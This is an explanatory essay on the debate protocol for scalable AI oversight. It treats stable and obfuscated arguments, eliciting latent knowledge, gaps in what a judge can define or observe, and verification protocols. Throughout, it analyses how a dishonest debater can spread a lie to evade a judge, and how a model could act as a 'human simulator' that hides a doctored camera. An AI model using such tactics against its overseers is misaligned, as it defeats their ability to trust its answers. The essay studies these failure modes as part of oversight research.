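| All 100 steps must hold | ρ = 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Bob wants Alice's payoff to be low. When the argument rests on a majority of studies, he loses 0.25 instead of 0.0625 if he lies, because he has to be badly wrong about some study and Alice can send that one to the judge. When all 100 steps must hold, he can spread his lie across them so that no step is off by more than 0.01. Lying then benefits him, and Alice would have got a higher payoff by agreeing with him and giving the wrong answer.

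Setting the stakes for ρ = 100 makes Bob honest again, but it leaves Alice only a ten-thousandth of a point for telling the truth. The margin η has to be smaller than that to have any effect. The bound on Bob's work grows with $1/\eta^2$, so it becomes about 390,000 times as large as it is with stakes set for ρ = 4.

The bound also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, because Bob may need a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. If Alice makes 100 subclaims at once, this factor is $2^{300}$ and the bound is useless, even though Bob's strategy in the example above was very simple. Alice should therefore split the argument in half each time, which reduces the factor to 64. Seven halvings cover up to 128 steps. When both halves must hold, ρ is 2, so her guaranteed payoff is $1/2^8$, or 1/256. A proof with a million steps takes 20 halvings, and the payoff falls to about one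 in two million. A developer might have to run about a million debates before training picked up a clear signal, which is hardly better than checking steps at random. The protocol saves a lot of work only when arguments are much more stable than proofs.

The version that Brown-Cohen and Irving announced in June 2025 defined stability more strictly. Errors had to shrink between the subclaims and the main claim, so that if Bob believed each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with about 95%. Barnes noted in a comment that this excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof. The revised theorem covers such arguments, but with a drawback. Developers could instead send mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program and use debate for those that rely on noisy evidence.

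The soundness theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The theorem also concerns average payoffs and does not imply that the judge can recognise the honest side in any particular debate. Finally, it requires Bob to have access to everything Alice knows. If she knew where the flaw was and he did not, she could pick out the subclaims he had underestimated. To address this, Irving proposes using two copies of the same model, or two very similar models, and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the text she is working from.

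### True answers without an argument

Some knowledge may never meet the conditions for completeness. In another comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes gives an example she credits to Christiano. A model is trained on a great deal of text in two languages and learns to translate between them without any dictionary or translated passages. Suppose it correctly identifies a phrase in a letter as a threat. The evidence for this is spread over millions of sentences in which the phrase and its neighbouring words occurred. Alice can't recall most of them, and a judge who read a few would learn little about what the phrase means.

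To win, Alice would need subclaims that she can answer, that settle what the phrase means, and that end in questions the judge can answer. If no such subclaims exist, the completeness theorem gives her no guarantee. Bob can give a low probability to any answer she offers, and she can't expose him because she has no subclaim on which he would have to contradict himself or the judge. She can avoid losing points by never accusing him of an error, but then her payoff is zero.

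A false answer also earns her about zero, so training does not favor the true one. The judge does not get an answer that the model had, and cannot tell this case from one where the model was guessing.

Soundness still holds, and a developer can use it to see how much to trust the trained model. With stakes set for ρ = 4 and a single split, an Alice who can argue for every true answer earns at least 0.0625 per debate. Suppose she averages 0.06, Bob plays close to his best, and η is 0.001. By the soundness inequality, the share of her answers that are right is then at least

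$$16\times(0.06-0.001)\approx 94\%$$

Now suppose she answers every question correctly but has only a learned intuition for 30% of them. If she earns nothing on those and 0.0625 on the rest, her average payoff drops to about 0.044, and the developer can conclude only that at least 68% of her answers are right. The guarantee is weaker but still true. If her payoff fell to zero, the developer would know that training had failed to produce answers with a checkable argument and could decline to use the model.

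All of this assumes that the human oracle answers the leaf questions correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and lists good human input as an assumption separate from stability.

How much this improves on the situation in 2020 depends on which problem one wanted to solve. Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. She had always regarded obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, because a judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that their work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. But it improves on ignoring suspicious arguments,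 because Bob can answer an obfuscated argument with about as much computing power as Alice used, and stable honest arguments still win.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works with Irving, suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a particular second theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could invent a different but correct proof, so checking the mathematics would not show the judge which proof was in the textbook. The honest debater would have to appeal to a sense of which proof is more natural, a sense mathematicians acquire by reading many proofs. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

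### Votes among pieces of evidence

Independent evidence is the main known source of stability. If eleven independent lines of evidence all support a conclusion and the majority decides the verdict, Bob has to cast doubt on six of them to reverse it. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that when the claims at the bottom of an argument have enough independent evidence, one can rebuild the argument to satisfy the original definition of stability. They adapted John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, which takes the majority output of several copies of each part.

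Votes help less under the revised definition. They make an argument stable if the conclusion itself rests on a vote. But if each of a hundred steps must pass its own vote, Bob can say that exactly one vote has gone wrong and that he doesn't know which, as he did with the hundred subclaims.

Voting also changes the claim in dispute. Suppose Alice has no stable argument that a drug is safe. She instead defends the claim that most of eleven lines of evidence indicate safety. Soundness now protects the judge against a false report of the vote, but the vote itself can still be wrong about the drug. If each line of evidence is misleading 10% of the time, independently of the others, most of them will mislead in about 3 cases out of 10,000. If all eleven come from a single laboratory, they may be right or wrong together, and the vote then misleads in 1 case out of 10.

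In that tenth case, an honest Alice would win because most of the evidence does indicate safety, and the judge would accept a dangerous drug. Treating evidence as independent when it isn't can make a false answer win, whereas an unstable argument only prevents a true answer from winning. Stability is therefore needed for usefulness, but once a developer relies on votes to obtain it, independence is needed for safety.

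Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if the pieces are independent, and leave the question open. This is especially hard to tell for learned intuitions. A developer could ask eleven language models what the phrase in the letter means and count their votes, but if the models were trained on largely the same text, they may all make the same mistake.

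## Claims that use concepts the judge does not have

Debaters may need a concept that the judge has never come across. Irving and colleagues consider a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics new to the judge. Alice says the proof's first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1,729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know most of the words in these statements, so the debaters have to narrow the dispute to a single small step of logic.

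### An inference about free functors

In the 2018 example, the disputed step comes from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. The free functor from sets to groups is a forgetful functor's left adjoint.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

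Alice accepts the first three statements and says the fourth is false. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong, because the argument has the same form as one about a royal family. The heir is the king's eldest child, there is only one king, and a king has only one eldest child, so there is only one heir. Alice can't then reject an earlier statement, because she began by saying that the fourth was the first mistake.

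The judge has verified that the fourth statement follows from the first three if every word keeps the same meaning throughout, but has not verified any of the first three. They rest on the debaters' agreement, which is evidence because Alice was looking for the first mistake and did not choose an earlier line. This evidence is only as reliable as Alice's knowledge of category theory, and it is weak if both debaters share a misconception.

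The condition about meanings matters even here. When mathematicians say left adjoints are unique, they mean unique up to isomorphism, so there may be many, as long as they all have the same structure. If the third statement uses "only one" in this loose sense and the fourth uses it strictly, the conclusion does not follow. A mathematician would notice the shift in meaning, but this judge needs a debater to point it out.

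Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy. They asked whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, and whether a debater could hide a flaw from both the judge and the opponent. When people can handle a concept mechanically, a judge can verify that the debaters followed the procedure. But people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. No such check exists for these concepts, and Irving and colleagues worried that it would be hard to hold debates about them.

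### Definitions ten levels deep

Some unfamiliar concepts have a definition in words the judge already knows. Contracts are full of them. A contract may allow a sale only to a "Permitted Transferee", define that term using "Affiliate", define "Affiliate" using "Control", and so on. Suppose the definitions go ten levels deep and each one uses five terms from the level below. Replacing every term with its definition, all the way down, gives

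$$5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$$

basic terms. At 200 words a minute, reading them would take more than 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks.

A debate needs only ten of these steps. Alice claims that a company is a Permitted Transferee, which for simplicity requires it to meet all five conditions in the definition. Bob names one he says it fails. Alice gives the definition of that condition, Bob picks one of its five parts, and after ten rounds they disagree about something in plain words, such as whether Ms Ito owns 30 shares. By then the judge has read ten definitions and has to look up only one fact. This was a computational gap because the judge lacked only the time to work through the definitions, even though the judge may still be unable to explain what a Permitted Transferee is.

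The judge could also learn the terms. The expanded text is so long mainly because it may repeat the same definitions. If the contract has only five terms at each level below the top, it contains 46 definitions, which a patient reader could study in an afternoon.

Either way, the judge needs to know that the definitions are the right ones. For a contract, the text settles this, and for most of mathematics, standard textbooks do. If Alice invents a convenient definition, Bob can point to the page that gives the right one.

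### Terms that only a trained person can apply

Tea tasters call a tea "brisk" if it tastes lively rather than flat. This definition helps only people who can already taste the difference. If only a trained ability to apply a term fixes its meaning, a debate cannot break "this tea is brisk" into further questions, so the claim is already a leaf question.

In 1953, the Dutch logician Evert Beth published a theorem that makes the distinction between the two kinds of concept more precise. Irving and colleagues do not use it, and the application to judges below goes beyond what it proves. The theorem concerns first-order theories, which are sets of statements built from words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" refer to individual objects. Suppose a theory *T* contains some familiar vocabulary and one new term, *P*. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation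 in Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways *T* can define *P*.

An explicit definition is a formula φ in the familiar vocabulary for which *T* implies

$$\forall x\,\big(P(x)\leftrightarrow\varphi(x)\big)$$

so that an object is *P* exactly when φ is true of it. An implicit definition gives no such formula, but it leaves no freedom about *P*. If two situations both fit *T*, contain the same objects and agree on all the familiar vocabulary, they also agree on which objects are *P*. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Beth definability theorem* compares this to an equation with exactly one real solution. For example, *x*³ + *x* = 10 picks out the number 2 without naming it. Beth proved that whenever a first-order theory defines a term implicitly, an explicit definition also exists.

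*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) gives the example of defining "tallest" explicitly in terms of "taller than", since the tallest person is the one who is taller than everyone else. Now suppose Ann is the tallest of three people in two situations, but Ben is taller than Cem in one and shorter in the other. The same person is tallest in both situations, but who is taller than whom differs, so "taller than" cannot be defined using only "tallest". Logicians call this way of showing that a term has no definition Padoa's method. It always works because, by Beth's theorem, every term without a definition has such a pair of situations.

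Let the familiar vocabulary be the judge's words, and let *T* be everything the debaters agree on. Either the new term can be defined in the judge's words, or there are two possible situations that the judge would describe identically but in which the term applies to different things. In the second case, Alice could be right in one situation and Bob in the other, and the judge could not tell from any description in those words which situation is real.

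This result has little bearing on informal concepts. Van Benthem points out that applying the theorem to a philosophical question first requires a formal language and a background theory, and nobody has a first-order theory of briskness. He adds that a definition may be too unwieldy for people to use. In *Finite-variable logics do not have weak Beth definability property*, Andréka (2014) proved a related result about the number of variables, which roughly measures how many objects a reader must keep track of at once. Sometimes every explicit definition needs more variables than the theory and the equivalent implicit definition do.

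The theorem also fails when restricted to finite situations, as *Logic for Unambiguous Context-Free Languages* (2016) notes. For example, suppose every second person in a queue wears a hat, starting with the second. This rule determines who wears a hat in any finite queue, but no single first-order formula about who stands ahead of whom picks out those people in every finite queue. A child who can count to two could understand the rule, so a concept can lack a first-order definition and still be easy to explain.

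Whether a definition exists also depends on which words count as the judge's. If a pathologist's verdict depends only on a digital image, "she would call this damaged" can in principle be defined in terms of pixels, by listing every image of that size that she would call damaged. The list would define her verdict but wouldn't determine whether the tissue is damaged.

### From the argument to the slide

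Checking an inference that uses a term is different from checking that the term applies to a particular case. In mathematics, a judge can often do both in the same way. For example, the judge can check whether something is a group by going through the conditions in the definition.

When a diagnosis depends on how tissue looks, a judge may be able to check the logic of an argument without being able to check its premises. Suppose Alice argues that tissue with blurred cell borders is damaged, that the borders on this slide are blurred, and that this tissue is therefore damaged. The judge can confirm that the conclusion follows without knowing what a cell is. But if Bob accepts the rule and denies that the borders are blurred, the judge cannot settle the disagreement by checking the argument's form.

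Alice can try to replace the look of the tissue with a measurement. She proposes calling a border blurred if the brightness takes more than eight pixels to change from dark to light, which the judge can check with a ruler. Bob then produces a slide of healthy tissue on which the change takes twelve pixels because the microscope was out of focus. Alice adds a condition about focus, and Bob looks for another exception. If the exceptions run out, they have found a definition, and the judge's gap has become computational. But Bob may find two slides that match on every measurement the judge can make and on which pathologists still give different verdicts. By Padoa's method, this shows that those measurements do not define the pathologists' concept. Unless someone finds a new measurement, the judge still has to rely on how the tissue looks.

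A thought experiment about the limits of debate seems to involve an even larger gap. A time traveller goes back to 1800 and has to convince a randomly chosen person that he played the video game Fortnite that day, while an equally well-informed opponent argues that he didn't. The judge has never heard of computers or the internet and knows next to nothing about electricity.

Most of the missing concepts, however, can be defined in words the judge knows. A video game is a machine that shows pictures and changes them when the player presses buttons, and a person in 1800 knew all of those words. If the opponent says that no such machine is possible, the debate can narrow to a claim about electricity that the judge can test. A judge in 1800 could connect a wire to Alessandro Volta's first battery, announced that year, and see it turn a compass needle, an effect that became widely known only in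 1820. A complete explanation of the game might take longer than the judge's lifetime, but the debate follows only one branch of it. A debate too short to reach an experiment would favour the opponent, who can appeal to what everyone in 1800 already believes.

The judge would find it harder to decide whether this traveller played Fortnite that day. A second traveller could explain the game equally well without ever having played it. Even if every inference about the game were correct, the judge would have no observation that distinguishes the two travellers. This is an evidence gap, and learning more about computers would not close it.

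### Two models of one vault

The traveller and the judge at least divide the world into people, machines and games in much the same way, but an AI system that learned its concepts from data might divide it differently. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's.

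Sometimes the mapping is easy. The AI might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the owner thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. To translate, one finds the points where the diamond is and checks which of the owner's descriptions fits them. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding the right correspondence between two ontologies "ontology identification".

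The AI's concepts may not correspond in any simple way to the judge's. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, training produces a model that predicts the camera image very well but has dropped the familiar variables for diamonds and robbers. Another AI might make long-term predictions using unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the AI's variables as concepts.

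*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal version of translation. Two ontologies describe the same behaviour with two lists of numbers, $\hat\lambda$ and $\lambda$. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ that turns the first list into the second:

$$\Psi\circ\hat\lambda=\lambda$$

A toy version of the vault shows why such a translation may not exist or may not be unique. Suppose the AI describes each situation with two numbers, the first for whether the diamond is present and the second for whether the camera shows it. The owner wants a single number, which is 1 if the diamond is present.

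| Situation | AI's numbers | True answer | Ψ reads the first number | Ψ reads the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theft in plain view | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft with a doctored camera | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the owner can confirm the answer only in the first two situations, both translations fit the confirmed answers perfectly, and so does any weighted average of them. Only the first translation gives the correct answer when the theft is hidden. The second is a simple case of what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the video. Methods for eliciting latent knowledge, meaning information a model has but does not output, are meant to make training favour the first translation.

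If the AI's description contains only the second number, "diamond safe" and "theft with a doctored camera" have the same description, so no function could return 1 for the safe diamond and 0 for the theft. This AI lacks the knowledge the owner wants to translate.

Comparing how the two models are built may not identify the right translation, because several translations can fit equally well. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) ignores the labels on the states and looks for a map that makes the two models' predictions about sensory data similar. But if a building is perfectly symmetrical, a map that swaps its east and west rooms fits as well as one that doesn't, and the two maps place the diamond in different rooms.

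Christiano and colleagues believe that debate would not solve ontology identification even if it worked as its designers hope. Debate can help people extend their own understanding step by step, but training may reach the same predictions with much less computation. They suggest that an AI able to explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than a future AlphaFold that only predicts the shape, so a developer with a fixed budget might be able to afford only the predictions.

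The owner can reject a plan without understanding the method of theft. The owner understands the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and a truthful "no" is enough. The unfamiliar concepts appear only in the reasons for that answer. In a debate, though, Alice still has to translate those reasons into claims about the diamond, and the judge needs grounds to accept the translation.

### Whether useful concepts are shared

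Optimists reply that useful concepts tend to be shared, or at least teachable, because people and AI systems predict the same world, so a concept that helps one should help the other. Christiano and colleagues thought the correct translation might "click into place" once people saw it. This hope did not satisfy them, because they wanted a procedure that would let people recognise the correct translation for any model.

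*Natural Latents* (2025) proves that translation between two agents' concepts is possible under certain conditions. The agents must make the same predictions about what they can observe, but they may explain the observations with different hidden quantities. Roughly, a hidden quantity is natural if separate parts of the observations each reveal it and if, once it is known, those parts give no further information about one another. The bias of a bent coin is approximately natural when two people each see the same two batches of a thousand flips. Either batch reveals the bias fairly accurately, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Any model that fully accounts for the resemblance between the batches must contain the bias in some form. The theorems allow for small departures from the conditions.

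The vault doesn't meet these conditions. A theft behind a doctored camera may leave only one trace, or none that the owner can see, so separate observations do not each reveal it. The assumption of equal predictions is also a problem because people would consult an AI precisely when it predicts better than they do.

*Natural Latents* cites people's ability to communicate in language as evidence that concepts do converge. A more direct test compares the internal representations of different AI systems, the lists of numbers into which they turn each image or text. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that these representations become more alike as models become more capable, even when one model works with images and another with text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across models, and even with the human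 brain, "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

Other researchers have found that some of the similarity comes from the measurement method. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the trend using a correction for chance, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results. After the correction, the growth in overall similarity with model size largely disappeared. As models grew, they still agreed more about which inputs are closest to one another, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) showed that the correction itself can remove the overall trend, because it applies to the highest score among many pairs of layers. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge overall, but the finding about close neighbours has held up.

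*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. Among language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, untrained models with random weights scored higher on a standard measure of similarity than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world. The trained models were much more alike in how they took in a problem than in how they turned it into an answer, and they were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

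The agreement about neighbours helps a judge somewhat, because the AI can explain a new slide by pointing to a similar one the person already understands. But two systems can agree on which slides are similar and still draw the line between healthy and damaged in different places. Similarity scores also don't measure whether a person can learn a distinction that no human has made before. A dog could not learn enough physics to judge a debate about it, and nobody has ruled out a comparable limit for people. A more direct test is to teach people a machine's concepts and see whether they can apply them to new cases.

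## Guarantees for a judge who lacks evidence

A judge may understand a debate and still lack the observation that would decide it. Irving and colleagues gave the extreme case in 2018, in which Alice says a coin landed heads, Bob says tails, and the judge never sees the coin. They considered such a debate useless. They raised the example while discussing questions about material too large for a judge to take in, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. The debaters can show the judge small pieces of the picture, but this helps only if they cannot fake them.

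No change to the rules can fix the coin debate. Alice and Bob can say anything regardless of how the coin fell, and the verdict depends only on what they say, so they play exactly the same game after heads as after tails. In this zero-sum game, Alice's best strategy guarantees her a certain chance of winning, and Bob's best strategy keeps her from doing better. If that chance is 70% when she is right, it is also 70% when she is wrong. The judge can learn something from perfect players only if the truth changes what the debaters can show or what the judge can see.

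### Evidence that people can hide but not fake

Economists have studied this condition since the early 1980s in disclosure games, where an informed party may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) is one origin of their best-known argument, unravelling.

Suppose each seller of a used electric car holds a certificate stating that the battery will last one, two, three, four or five more years. All five are equally likely, and the buyer will pay $1,000 for each year she expects. If every seller kept quiet, she would expect three years and pay $3,000. Sellers with four or five years left would get more by showing their certificates. Once they do, the buyer expects an average of two years from the sellers who stay silent and offers them $2,000, so sellers with three years left show their certificates too. The offer to silent sellers then falls to $1,500,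 and sellers with two years left do the same. Only sellers with one year left gain nothing by showing their certificates, so the buyer can infer that any seller who stays silent has one year left.

This works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a certificate. If half of all sellers never had the battery tested, a silent seller may simply have no certificate to show. The buyer's estimate for a silent seller's battery then settles at about 2.57 years, and sellers whose batteries have one or two years left can stay silent and pass as untested.

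A second informed party can expose them. Suppose a rival has a copy of every certificate and wants the buyer to pay as little as possible. The seller shows her the fours and fives, and the rival shows her the ones and twos. Even a naive buyer, who assumes three years whenever nobody shows her anything, then gets every tested car right, because the only certificates she doesn't see are the threes. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between informed parties is not generally enough for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But the judge has less need of scepticism or prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are by design in debate.

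Each side must also be able to show the evidence that hurts its opponent. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working for a given customer, and each company can let customers find out whether its own drug would work for them. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work.

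| | Company 1's share of customers | Company 2's share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses | 25% | 25% |
| Only company 1 discloses | 20% | 40% |
| Both disclose | 34% | 34% |

Each company sells more by disclosing nothing, whatever its rival does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies worked together to maximise total sales, both would disclose. Competition also leads to disclosure if each company can disclose the facts about the other's drug. In a debate, Bob therefore needs access to the evidence against Alice's answer, including any she would rather withhold. He should also be able to show it with little effort, because *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that when disclosure is costly, adding informed parties can leave the judge worse off.

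If sellers could forge certificates, every seller would claim five years and every rival would claim one, and the buyer would learn nothing from either claim, as with the unseen coin. *Verification Required*, a 2026 study of persuasion by language models, summarises the classic result that uncheckable talk may become uninformative as the parties' interests diverge. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite an exception from Battaglini, in which two advisers can reveal everything through uncheckable talk if the question has several dimensions. This exception does not help in a zero-sum debate with two possible verdicts, because the argument about the coin still applies.

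### A world seen one feature at a time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses debates in which the judge cannot see the whole world. In its "feature debate", the world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The debaters are asked for the value of some function *f* of these features, and both can see the entire list. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*.

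The model assumes that debaters reveal features truthfully, because the judge can check any one feature and the opponent could expose a lie. The judge knows the prior probability of each possible world and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate of *f* does better.

If *f* depends on at most *N* features, the true answer wins, because either debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone. With *N* + 1 relevant features, the worst-case error can already be as large as possible.

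Their simplest counterexample is a claim that many things are all true. Suppose a bridge has ten critical bolts, each sound with probability 1/2 as far as the judge knows, and in fact all ten are sound. Alice says the bridge is safe, Bob says it isn't, and each has five turns. Alice reveals five sound bolts. Bob spends his turns on the colour of the paint. The judge now thinks the chance that the other five bolts are all sound is

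$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5=\tfrac{1}{32}\approx 3\%$$

and Bob wins without having said anything false.

Alice loses because she can only reveal single features. In the prime-counting debate, she could make claims about whole ranges. If she could similarly claim that all ten bolts are sound, Bob would have to name a bad one, and the judge would need to inspect only that bolt. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success. In their example, two debaters dispute whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The argument continues until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel.

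The model works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against an answer. Each debater then presents their strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. But giving both sides equal speaking time can hide from the judge how much more evidence one side has. Suppose the judge starts with even odds, six pieces of evidence each double the odds of "yes", and two each halve them. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 1. After two turns each, the judge has heard two pieces for each side and is back at even odds. The judge's odds start to move towards 16 to 1 only from the third turn, when the debater for "no" has run out of evidence.

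*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how a judge can detect an imbalance in the evidence without hearing all of it. In the paper's example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. The politician believes there were 40 increases, 32 supporting one side and eight the other, but does not know which side has the 32. Two biased economists know every case. The politician has time to check four examples from each, and either economist can easily find four that support their own side.

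The politician can announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples, and promise to side with whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 examples can put together 35,960 different sets, and one with eight can put together only 70. The economist with more evidence therefore has the highest-ranked set with probability

$$\frac{35{,}960}{35{,}960+70}\approx 99.8\%$$

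even though the ranking has nothing to do with the quality of the examples. Neither economist needs to know what evidence the other has. If each does know, Heckett and Conitzer prove that there are rules whose error shrinks even faster as the imbalance grows. The politician still has to be able to tell whether an example is genuine, and a count of examples doesn't show whether the minimum wage caused the changes.

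Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, honest debaters can influence what else the judge learns by choosing which true claims to present and in what order.

### Checking a predictor against fresh cases

A judge who can collect some data does not have to rely only on what the debaters show. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask how much data such a judge needs to check a predictor that someone else trained. They call the task PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. The prover is whoever trained the predictor, and the verifier is the judge.

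Let $L(h)$ be the probability that a predictor *h* gives the wrong label to a randomly chosen case, and let $L(\mathcal{H})$ be the lowest error that predictors in some class $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. The verifier wants a predictor with

$$L(h)\le L(\mathcal{H})+\varepsilon$$

for a small margin ε. Completeness means that with an honest prover, the verifier ends up with such a predictor with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a worse predictor with probability at most δ.

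The verifier can easily estimate $L(h)$ by trying the predictor on a few hundred random cases. But an error of 15% might be excellent or terrible, depending on how well other predictors in the class do. The prover therefore has to show that none of them does much better.

In one example, each predictor has a dose cutoff and predicts that a patient will respond to a drug if the dose is above it. The prover claims that no cutoff has an error below 15%, and points to two groups that each make up 15% of patients: those who took less than 20 mg and responded, and those who took more than 30 mg and did not. A cutoff below 20 mg is wrong about everyone in the second group, and a cutoff of 20 mg or more is wrong about everyone in the first, so the error is always at least 15%. The verifier can confirm the sizes of the two groups from a modest random sample.

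Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to predictors that join *d* separate cutoffs. Learning a good one takes a number of samples proportional to *d*, but verifying one takes only about $\sqrt{d}$ if the verifier accepts an error of up to twice the best possible plus ε. With 10,000 cutoffs, verifying takes on the order of 100 samples instead of the 10,000 needed for learning, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

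For a broad class of functions that includes decision trees, the verifier can also work with only random labeled cases, while the prover chooses cases and looks up their labels. The verifier asks the prover for many labels, including some it already knows, so a prover who lies is likely to get one of those wrong.

However, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of functions for which a verifier who must choose a predictor from the class needs about as many random samples as a learner, no matter how much data the prover has. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives more classes for which a prover helps.

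Unlike the debate about the scan-reading network, PAC verification tests whether a predictor is right about the world. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a client who hires a company to train a model. Even with proof that the company ran the training as promised, the client would not know whether the data were skewed or whether a correct run had produced a bad model by chance. Checking the model against fresh cases would reveal the resulting errors.

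### One experiment to settle a dispute

With two competing provers, the verifier may need to observe the truth only once. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction can require making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope. With help from only one untrusted prover, the researcher would need on the order of 100 such experiments to estimate a model's error to within one percentage point.

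Canetti and colleagues assume two provers, at least one of whom is honest. The researcher picks proteins at random and asks both provers for the experimental results and the models' predictions. Where the provers agree, the researcher accepts their answer. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher checks one disputed value and from then on believes the prover who got it right. A more precise version can separate two models with nearly equal error rates. In that version, the provers settle disputes about large sums by the same halving method as in the prime count.

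The researcher must be able to choose which case to test. Canetti and colleagues prove that if the researcher can learn the truth only for random cases, the number of observations must again grow as the allowed error shrinks, to at least 100 for an error of one percentage point. The protocol also gives no protection if both provers tell the same lie.

Other researchers study claims about whole populations. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) summarizes a central result about estimating how many of *N* possible types occur in a population. This takes roughly *N* samples without help but only about $\sqrt{N}$ with an untrusted prover, or about a thousand samples for a million possible types.

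The wording of the claim can matter even more. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) compares two claims about a dataset with *k* possible kinds of record. A buyer needs about $\sqrt{k}$ samples to verify that all the kinds are equally common. A prover doesn't help, because the buyer could work out what an honest prover would say about a perfectly even dataset. With a prover's help, the buyer needs only a fixed number of samples to verify that the kinds are far from equally common, however large *k* is.

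The seller can convince the buyer that a dataset is uneven through a blind test. The buyer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a record from the dataset or pick one of the *k* kinds at random, then shows the seller the resulting kind and asks which method produced it. If all kinds are equally common in the dataset, the seller can only guess and is right half the time. If the dataset is uneven enough, a seller who knows it well might be right 75% of the time, and a few dozen rounds will reveal the difference. Canonne and colleagues also cover two sellers who each know only their own dataset and want to convince a buyer that the datasets differ. This too takes only a fixed number of samples.

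### When the judge cannot read the evidence

In all of these results, the judge can recognise the deciding fact when it appears. The buyer can read a certificate, the politician can check a historical record, and the researcher can read the result of an experiment. The guarantees therefore cover an evidence gap if someone can produce evidence that nobody can fake, or if the judge can sample the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as in experiments that hide a passage of text from the judge. The guarantees don't cover a car whose battery nobody has tested, because neither party has evidence to show.

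In the tissue slide example, the evidence is already available. But if a slide of damaged tissue and a slide of healthy tissue match on everything this judge can see or measure, the debaters are playing the same game before this judge in both cases, even though they can point to any part of either slide. By the argument about the coin, Alice then wins equally often whether the tissue is damaged or healthy.

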